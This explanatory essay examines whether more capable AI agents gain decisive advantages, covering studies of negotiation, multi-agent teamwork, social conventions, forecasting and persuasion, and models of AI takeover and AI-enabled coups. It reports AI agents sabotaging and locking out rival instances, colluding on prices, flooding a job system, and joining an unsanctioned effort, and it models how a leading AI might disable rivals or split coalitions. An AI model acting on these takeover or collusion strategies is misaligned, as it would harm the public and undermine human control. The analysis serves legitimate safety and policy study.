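Capability seems to predict results better within a family of models than between families. According to Liang and Xu, employees' Claude agents traded real belongings in Anthropic's Project Deal, and the more capable agents bought at lower prices and sold at higher ones. This seems to differ from the earlier results but is compatible with them, because all of those agents came from one company. Liang and Xu also found, in a comparison within OpenAI's range, that replacing a buyer with a weaker model reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%.

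An advantage in general capability may also shrink once everyone has good tools. *PieArena* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions that have extra software to help them negotiate. The weaker models improved a great deal with the software, and the leading ones only modestly.

General capability helps less than we might expect, partly because an agent can know what an opponent wants without using that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents could usually say what the other side wanted, but they didn't turn that knowledge into a plan for trading concessions over several rounds. Opening offers and reactions to the latest message had more influence on the result.

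Specialised training can teach some of this missing skill. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a fairly small model to buy products from a seller whose lowest acceptable price it didn't know. Whenever a deal was possible, they rewarded the model with its share of the available gains:

reward = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

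For example, a price of $35 gives a reward of 0.75 when the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30. At first, the model opened with offers close to its full budget. It then learned to start very low, which led to many failed negotiations, and finally learned to combine low offers with persuasion. After training, it captured more of the gains than leading models over ten times its size, and it also did well against stronger sellers it had not faced in training.

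## How does coordination among AI agents limit or multiply what one can do?

In most of the experiments so far, each AI agent played for itself. Developers also run agents in groups whose members divide up work, compete for the same resources and copy one another's habits. A group can achieve more than its best member could alone, but it can also limit what that member achieves.

### Does a strong agent gain from partners?

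*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget as a single agent, so that a team wouldn't win simply by doing more computation.

They tested four kinds of team. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the workers talk to each other. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the preprint of the same study, give the average success rates:

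| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

Hybrid teams did about as well as decentralised ones in finance and planning. On the sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands into a computer, using a centralised team cut the success rate from 34% to 28%. Averaged over all the tasks and team structures, using a team made almost no difference (−0.3%).

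Teams helped most where the work divided naturally. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news, and the coordinator combined what they found. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it.

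Communication between agents also used up the token budget (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process). A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a decentralised team about 26, so a budget of 4,800 tokens allowed roughly 670 tokens a turn for the single agent and 180 for the team.

The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. This rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the two sets used to check it. The decentralised team's small gain in office work is an exception. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule, not a universal law.

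If the rule holds, a more capable agent needs partners less, because it passes the threshold on more tasks. But the rule assumes a fixed budget, and a government or company in a serious contest may be willing to pay for ten agents even if they do only slightly better than one. The tests also used models such as GPT-5, which newer models have surpassed, and two of the six test sets had only 20 tasks each.

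Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams doing web research. Teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator beat teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers, in all three companies' models. An AI commander may therefore add little if its subordinates can't do the work, though the study tested only one kind of task.

### Experts in committees

A strong agent in a team of equals has to persuade the others. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put four models in a group, let them discuss a problem for four rounds and took a majority vote. The best-informed model had one vote in four, so its answer needed at least two other votes to win a majority.

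Teams of AI models did worse than their best member on five sets of difficult questions, with shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1%. If the best member would get 80% of the questions right, a 25% shortfall means the team gets 60% right. The teams fell short even when told who the expert was, whereas human teams usually match their best member on such problems once they know who it is. The models tended to average the expert's view with everyone else's, and larger teams diluted the expert's view more.

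Compromising with every member also protected the teams from bad advice, because it limits the influence of any one member, whether highly capable or malicious. When Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage its team, the team's performance hardly changed.

Newer models can be better at combining what each agent knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent held private facts that together favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

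More capable agents don't reliably work better together. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to help others and lost nothing by helping, and found that capability did not predict cooperation. The computer scientist Diyi Yang, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job.

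### Competing for a scarce resource

Agents can also hinder each other when they aren't on a team. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies seven agents that repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource with room for C of them, like electric car drivers deciding whether to go to a charging station. If C or fewer try to use it, those who tried gain a point and those who held back lose one. If more than C try, the system overloads and the scores reverse. The agents see how many tried in recent rounds, but they don't know the capacity.

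In the simplest version, each of the N agents tries at random with probability C/N. In the more sophisticated versions, the agents use different language models to predict demand and adjust their behaviour based on their results. In the most sophisticated version, they also form groups with agents that behave similarly.

Whether sophistication helped depended on the ratio of capacity to population, C/N. Below about 0.5, the simple agents overloaded the system least. Above about 0.6, the most sophisticated agents almost never overloaded it. With room for one agent out of seven, the chance that two or more simple agents try at once is:

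1 − (6/7)^7 − 7 × (1/7) × (6/7)^6 = 26%

The most sophisticated agents overloaded the same system 91.5% of the time. If the system had room for five, the simple agents would still overload it 36% of the time, while the sophisticated ones would almost never do so.

This happened because the sophisticated agents stopped acting independently and usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Three agents trying to use a resource at the same time will overload it if it has room for two, but not if it has room for four. Forming groups wasn't always harmful, since without groups all seven agents might move together. In a version with 15 agents, forming groups reduced overload by 12 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and increased it by 9 percentage points when capacity was 67%.

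Some agents did well even though the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, those that tended to follow their model's prediction won 84% of rounds. An agent that never tried for the resource would have won 91.5%, because staying away counts as a win when a round is overloaded. Few of the actual agents' wins came from getting the resource.

The comparison also favours the simple agents because their probability was set to C/N, which makes average demand equal capacity. The sophisticated agents had to find a suitable rate themselves. The language models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Johnson chose them because small devices can run them, and reports that larger commercial models did even worse in a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), which found that its agents coordinated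 no better than humans or simple rules.

Current models can overload a system too. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automated requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Better forecasting helps one agent only if the others don't make the same forecast. If every agent predicts that a charging station will be empty, they all go and it is full. An agent far more capable than the others could exploit their mistakes, but Johnson didn't test that.

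### How few agents can change a group's habits?

One agent can sometimes change how a whole population behaves, even if it isn't clever. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a list. Both gained points if their picks matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds, and none knew that it belonged to a larger group. Populations of 24 agents still settled on a single name, usually within about 15 rounds.

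The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. These committed agents won over the whole population once there were enough of them, but the share required varied widely. In one case with the model Llama 3, 2% was enough, which was a single agent in a population of 48. With the older Llama 2, it took as many as 67%. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%.

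The threshold depends on which name the group already uses and which one the committed agents promote. Populations lean towards some names even when individual agents show no preference at first, and it is much easier to push a population in the direction it leans. With Llama 3.1, the population abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. The change probably wouldn't have happened without the single agent that converted the other 47, but that agent succeeded because of the group's existing bias and its own commitment to one name.

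*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used a mathematical model of large populations to estimate the share of a population needed to replace one name with another, for every pair of names in several lists. With one DeepSeek model, 3% of the population could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. These thresholds changed with population size before levelling off in large groups, so results from 24 agents may not apply to thousands.

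They also found that committed agents can sometimes succeed by way of a third option. Suppose it takes 60% of a population to replace A with B directly, but only 20% to replace A with C and 25% to replace C with B. A group of 25% can then establish B by pushing first for C and then for B. In one DeepSeek population, an indirect route made possible a change that no number of committed agents could achieve directly. But fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate step reduced the total commitment needed.

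These experiments are about conventions that have no right answer, such as which side of the road to drive on. The agents have no reason to prefer one name over another except that others use it, so an agent that never switches names has unusual influence.

Even on questions of fact, one liar can mislead an agent that is too trusting. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of some models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed at about 85%.

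### One model as many instances

Whether a model counts as one exceptional agent depends on whether we count its instances together or separately. In the Diplomacy games described earlier, instances of Cicero together won 83% of the games, but each instance won only 20%.

Under Lanchester's square law, 1,000 AI instances have 100 times the fighting strength of 100 instances, but only if they share a goal and coordinate well enough to achieve it.

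Instances of one model are very similar, so they may make the same choice without communicating. This makes coordination easier when they all need to make the same choice and harder when they need to make different ones. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a shared software project, 18 of them gave their separate branches of the code the same name.

Copies that think alike can also lose most of the advantage of numbers. Suppose each approach to a problem has a 5% chance of working. If 100 copies try 100 independent approaches, the chance that at least one works is 99.4%. If they think alike and try only five approaches, the chance is only 23%. Whatever misleads one copy is also likely to mislead the others.

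Many copies are most useful when each can work separately. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working alone on assigned sections of the code found 21 using 6.5 million, about a third as many per token. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside those sections. Within them, the two methods seemed about equally efficient. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to look.

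The ability of each instance still mattered. A group running another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, found 41 flaws in the same kind of search.

Groups did much worse when each agent's work depended on the others'. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. The older models often wrote conflicting code and then abandoned it. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked in the same files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

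Agents can also work together without being asked. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined one unsanctioned effort.

### When instances become rivals

Instances of the same model may not want the same result. Training gives a model general dispositions, but much of what an instance tries to do comes from its instructions. Two companies in a price war might both use the same model, and each would tell its instance to win. On this argument, a million instances, each working for a different user, are closer to a million equally skilled rivals than to one giant agent.

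In an experiment by Anthropic, three instances of one model each had instructions to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

How these conflicts ended depended on the model. Each model was run 120 times. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one instance shutting the others out or never ended, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of those truces, the instances agreed to test which language ran the program fastest, and the losers gave up their original goal. The more capable models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so they weren't simply gentler.

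Agents instructed to compete can still end up cooperating, because rivals can gain by working together against someone else. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could send private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they matched one another's prices by watching a public list. Agents can therefore form a coalition without discussing it, at least when each can see what the others do. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and agents from different developers might find it harder to predict one another.

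The argument that different instructions create many small rivals also depends on instances being spread fairly evenly among users. Suppose a company runs 200,000 of a million instances under one set of instructions, and 80,000 customers run ten each. The company is one party among 80,001, but it has 20% of the total strength. In Tullock's formula, it wins 20% of the time at r = 1. At r = 3, it wins almost always unless the customers combine against it.

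## Could an AI far more capable than its rivals escape these limits?

In most contests so far, the strongest player was only a few times as strong as each rival, so the others could often beat it by combining. A much larger lead might prevent this. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to build an AI far more intelligent than people could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals combined.

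His argument holds only if three things are true. The leader's advantage must grow, for example because the AI helps to improve itself. Rivals must be unable to copy the AI or stop it in time. And the leader must be able to use superior ability to gain control over governments, armies and resources.

### How fast does the lead grow?

Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He notes that the leader in past technology races was usually a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, but if it lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts.

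The same head start is worth more when abilities grow faster. If strength doubles every d months and a rival is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as strong as that rival. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead of six equal rivals. In Tullock's formula with r = 3, its chances of winning are:

| Strength doubles every | Leader's strength, relative to each rival | Wins if the six fight separately | Wins if the six combine |
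|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 57% | 4% |
| 4 months | 8 times | 99% | 70% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | Almost always | Almost always |

The six rivals can still win by combining in the slowest-growth case, but combining is useless in the fastest-growth case, because together they then have less than 1% of the leader's strength.

However, if the doubling time stays the same, so does the ratio. The leader pulls further ahead only if growth speeds up or the rivals fall further behind. Strength in the formula also means strength in the contest itself, which may not double every time an AI's computing power or test scores do.

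### Can rivals defend themselves in time?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the race between a leading AI's attack and the next AI's defence. They assume that each AI seeks power and that the leader will try to disable all the others as soon as it can. If the attack takes a time AT to prepare, the defence takes DT, and the second AI lags behind by LT, then the leader ends up alone when:

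AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time cancels out because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the second AI is ready on day 18 and survives. If the lag is 60 days, the attack comes on day 30, but the defence isn't ready until day 63.

The leader's chance of gaining complete control falls sharply as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival's lag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 days. With the same attack and defence times, the leader succeeds against a single rival if the lag is more than 27 days, which happens 55% of the time. Against six rivals with independent lags, it succeeds only if all six are more than 27 days behind, and the chance of that is 0.55^6, or about 3%. The rivals don't need to coordinate, because one well-timed defence denies the leader complete control.

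Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks may nevertheless be quicker to prepare than defences, at least in cyberwarfare. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, and each side has found one at random. The defender fixes the flaw it found, but 99% of the time the attacker has found a different one. Heavy investment helps the defender more. If the defender fixes 90 flaws, an attacker who has found one gets in only 10% of the time, though an attacker who has found ten still gets in 67% of the time.

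The model is a race with a guaranteed winner, so it leaves out failed attacks. It also assumes that only the leader can attack. Rivals who saw the danger coming could strike first, and a long takeoff would give them a chance to do so.

### Does superior technology lead to control?

A large lead in one kind of power doesn't always let a state dominate other states. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it couldn't keep the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe. Bostrom discusses this case and suggests that human governments hold back for reasons an AI might not have, such as aversion to risk, moral rules and disagreement among the people who would have to act.

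In *The Future of Warfare Will Continue to Be Human*, Hickman (2020) argues that better technology does little to predict who wins wars. He cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that the technologically superior side won 8 of 16 wars between 1956 and 1992. The other side often adapted by dispersing, hiding and changing its tactics.

Sixteen wars are too few to show that technology makes no difference. If the superior side had a 70% chance of winning each war, it would still win eight or fewer of 16 about 7% of the time. The sample also leaves out some very one-sided conflicts that never became wars because the weaker side gave in. Biddle's finding concerns better weapons, which opponents overcame with better tactics. An AI with superior strategic ability might produce the better tactics too, so Hickman's evidence applies most strongly to an AI that is good at designing weapons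 but no better than people at using them.

### Pinball and the limits of prediction

Even an AI with a huge lead might be unable to predict the results of its actions. Heninger (2023) argues in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that chaotic systems limit any intelligence, however great, because they quickly turn tiny uncertainties into large ones.

His example is a simplified pinball table with three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. The player wants the ball to bounce among them for as long as possible. If the ball is slightly off course, it hits the curved edge of a disk at a slightly different angle and leaves in a different direction. The error then grows as the ball travels to the next disk. With L for the distance between disks and R for their radius, the error after N bounces is at least:

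(2L/R)^N × initial error = 5^N × initial error

An error in the ball's position the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball may miss the disk. Measuring the ball's position more precisely wouldn't help, because under quantum mechanics this makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

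Better measurements extend the forecast slowly. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre lets the player predict about three bounces, and one a million times more accurate adds only about eight more. If conflicts were like this, an AI with far better information than its rivals could see only slightly further ahead.

### Acting without predicting far ahead

Good pinball players still beat bad ones by a wide margin because they keep the ball where they can predict its motion well enough to win. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, avoiding the chaotic part of the table.

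An agent can also correct its course as it goes. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and correct its path just as precisely. The error would grow to only half a millimetre by the next disk, and the player could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely. If the player could correct the path only once every six bounces, the error would reach 1.6 metres. Reacting quickly can therefore help more than predicting far ahead, which favours an AI that thinks much faster than its rivals.

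An agent can correct a mistake only if it can see what is happening and change it. An AI commanding an army might notice a mistake at once and still have to wait hours for its troops to move. Some mistakes can't be corrected at all, such as an attack that reveals the AI's intentions.

An agent that can't tell which plan will work can hedge by trying several. If it has five independent plans, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Hedging works only if a failed plan doesn't warn the rivals or destroy the means of trying the others.

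Some chance will remain whatever the agent does. Suppose that 30% of seven-sided contests are decided at random by events that nobody can foresee or correct. A player who always won the rest would still win about 74% of all contests, 60 percentage points more than the 14% expected if all seven sides were evenly matched.

### How well do AI systems forecast?

The best current evidence on prediction comes from tournaments in which AI systems and people estimate the probabilities of real events. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares the combined forecast of its ten best bots with that of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, the two groups answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. A negative score below means that the professionals did better.

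| Tournament | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the two 2026 tournaments was small enough to be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot in the summer. Nine had done so in the spring.

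In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

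AI systems have also begun to win open competitions. They finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in a Metaculus competition that ended in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, admits that language models are now close to the best human forecasters, a year after saying they couldn't compete. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

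AI systems are therefore about as good as the best people at forecasting, while in chess they are far better. This may be because world events are so unpredictable that top forecasters are already near the limit, or because AI systems have only just caught up and will soon move ahead. We can't yet tell from the scores which is right, though an older study suggests that forecasting skill can make a large difference. According to the Hindustan Times, the study found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

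Adding more AI forecasters doesn't necessarily help. In the summer tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the best ten. The tournament questions are also about events that the forecasters mostly can't influence, while an AI in a conflict would have to predict rivals trying to mislead it.

### Could an AI persuade its rivals not to combine?

An AI that can't overpower a coalition might persuade some of the coalition's members to leave. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

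The human persuaders had strong reasons to do well. The best in each expert group could win up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, helped to choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers compared the change in people's ratings with the change after a chat with an AI about a neutral subject:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
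|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The gap between the debaters and the AI in the same experiment narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but the debaters' own persuasiveness improved so little that the change could be due to chance.

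The AI seems to have won mainly by providing more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

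In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Persuasion can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when little is at stake.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. An AI trying to hold an alliance together would probably have to keep persuading its partners.

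### Persuading people who expect manipulation

These experiments don't show that an AI could persuade hostile rivals who know what it is trying to do. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The participants had volunteered for a paid study, had little to lose by changing their minds and heard from only one persuader at a time. A government deciding whether to join an alliance would have advisers, and it could consult an AI of its own or refuse to talk.

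Some evidence suggests that an AI can persuade people even when they oppose its position. Among those who initially disagreed with the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But disagreeing with a policy is different from believing that the speaker wants to defeat you. In Diplomacy, the human players knew that a program was among their rivals, and they adopted Cicero's suggestions only about half as often as those of other humans. Newer models may do better, though nobody has repeated that test with them.

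Slightly better persuasion could still help break up a coalition. In the earlier voting game, the major player found the one ally it needed about a third of the time when each of the four minors was 90% likely to keep an agreement to resist. If persuasion lowers that likelihood to 80%, the major finds an ally 59% of the time. Persuading all four to join would be much harder, and the major's rivals could use their own AI systems to argue against it.

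### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals who fear a decisive lead could act before it appears. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain sole control of a superintelligent AI, others would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the AI's training, then attack power supplies or data centres. Each state would know that the others could do this, so none would try to race ahead.

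Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the situation between the major powers, because large AI projects are easy to find and to damage. To make it more stable, they recommend that states agree on which acts would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections.

Sabotage requires less coordination than balancing because one successful saboteur can delay the leader, while a coalition may need several states to fight together. If each of six rivals independently has a 30% chance of successful sabotage, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. But each may hope that another will take the risk. If this lowers each rival's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 47%.

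The threat also has to be credible, and this depends on timing. Suppose a rival considers domination by the leader and a major war equally bad. Let q be the chance that the leader will dominate if left alone, s the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and w the chance that sabotage would start a war. Sabotage is worth the risk if:

q·s > w

With a 20% risk of war, the rival's decision might change as follows:

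| Stage of the race | Leader dominates if left alone (q) | Sabotage would work (s) | Domination averted (q·s) | Worth a 20% risk of war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 80% | 8% | No |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| Late | 90% | 20% | 18% | No |

Early on, the danger is too uncertain for rivals to justify a strike, and later the leader may be too well protected for one to succeed. Rivals can deter the leader only if they can recognise the period in between and the leader knows they can.

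Critics doubt that states could reliably use sabotage to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence, whereas they can see a nuclear attack, and that no clear threshold would justify a response. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, question whether sabotage would be reliable and warn that it could escalate. Destroying one data centre may achieve little if developers spread an AI's training over many sites or a stolen copy survives elsewhere.

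Simulated crises give some indirect support to the worry about escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Deadlines also changed how the models fared, with GPT-5.2 winning none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. A state watching a rival approach superintelligence would face something like a deadline.

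These games had only two sides, and language models playing characters may behave differently from real governments. The games also tested threats in general, not threats to sabotage an AI project. Still, they suggest that states should be careful about relying on AI advisers in such a crisis.

### What analysts assume about rivalry

Analysts disagree about the effects of very capable AI partly because they make different assumptions about chance and coordination. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, considers sudden "wonder weapons", broader shifts in power between states, AI that helps non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and general instability. Mitre and Predd don't predict which will happen, and they recommend policies that would work in many futures.

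They also argue that how well institutions adopt a new technology has usually mattered more than who invented it first. This conclusion assumes that people will still have to coordinate the slow work of changing armies, companies and laws. If AI agents can do most of that work themselves, a short head start becomes more valuable.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes nearly the opposite assumption. It argues that a small group could use AI to seize power because the group would need fewer people to cooperate. Past coups needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. AI systems could replace them, especially if developers made the systems loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, or gave a few people sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

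A rough calculation shows how much replacing people with AI could help a coup. If a coup needs 20 people and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, all 20 obey only 1% of the time. If AI systems that always obey replace 17 of them, the chance that the other three all obey is 51%. But the AI systems might also refuse, and instances of one model would probably all make the same decision. If the model as a whole has an 80% chance of obeying, the coup gets the cooperation it needs 41% of the time. Training a model to refuse could therefore block thousands of instances at once, unless the people staging the coup can retrain it.

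The Cooperative AI Foundation's report by Hammond and colleagues mostly assumes that many AI agents will interact and that none will control the rest. It divides the resulting failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion where agents ought to compete. Making each AI serve its owner faithfully is not enough to prevent conflict, because the owners may want different things.

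Hammond and colleagues also argue that interaction can amplify chance. Agents that keep adapting to one another can create feedback loops, and a small change in how they are connected can greatly alter how the whole group behaves. This would make it harder for any one agent to plan a takeover, but it could also produce a disaster that no agent wanted. Their conclusions apply less well if one agent gets far enough ahead to ignore or disable the others.

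### Would one advanced AI be safer than many?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many superintelligent AIs to a world with one. They imagine each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A takeover by one AI would then give people a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are many AIs, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side, and people might survive by joining a coalition, as small states do. They accept that wars between AIs could kill bystanders, so a single AI might be safer if such wars were common.

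This argument depends on how much support people would need from the AIs. If each AI independently has a 10% chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one of ten does is 65%. The chance that at least three do is 7%, which is lower than the 10% chance of a good outcome with a single AI. If safety required 30% of the AIs to support humanity, a larger population would make a good outcome even less likely, because the share that does would settle near 10%.

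It also assumes that the AIs' values are independent. If developers train them in similar ways, the same mistake could affect them all. In the extreme case, either every AI shares human values or none does, so the chance that at least one of ten will help is still 10%, the same as for a single AI.
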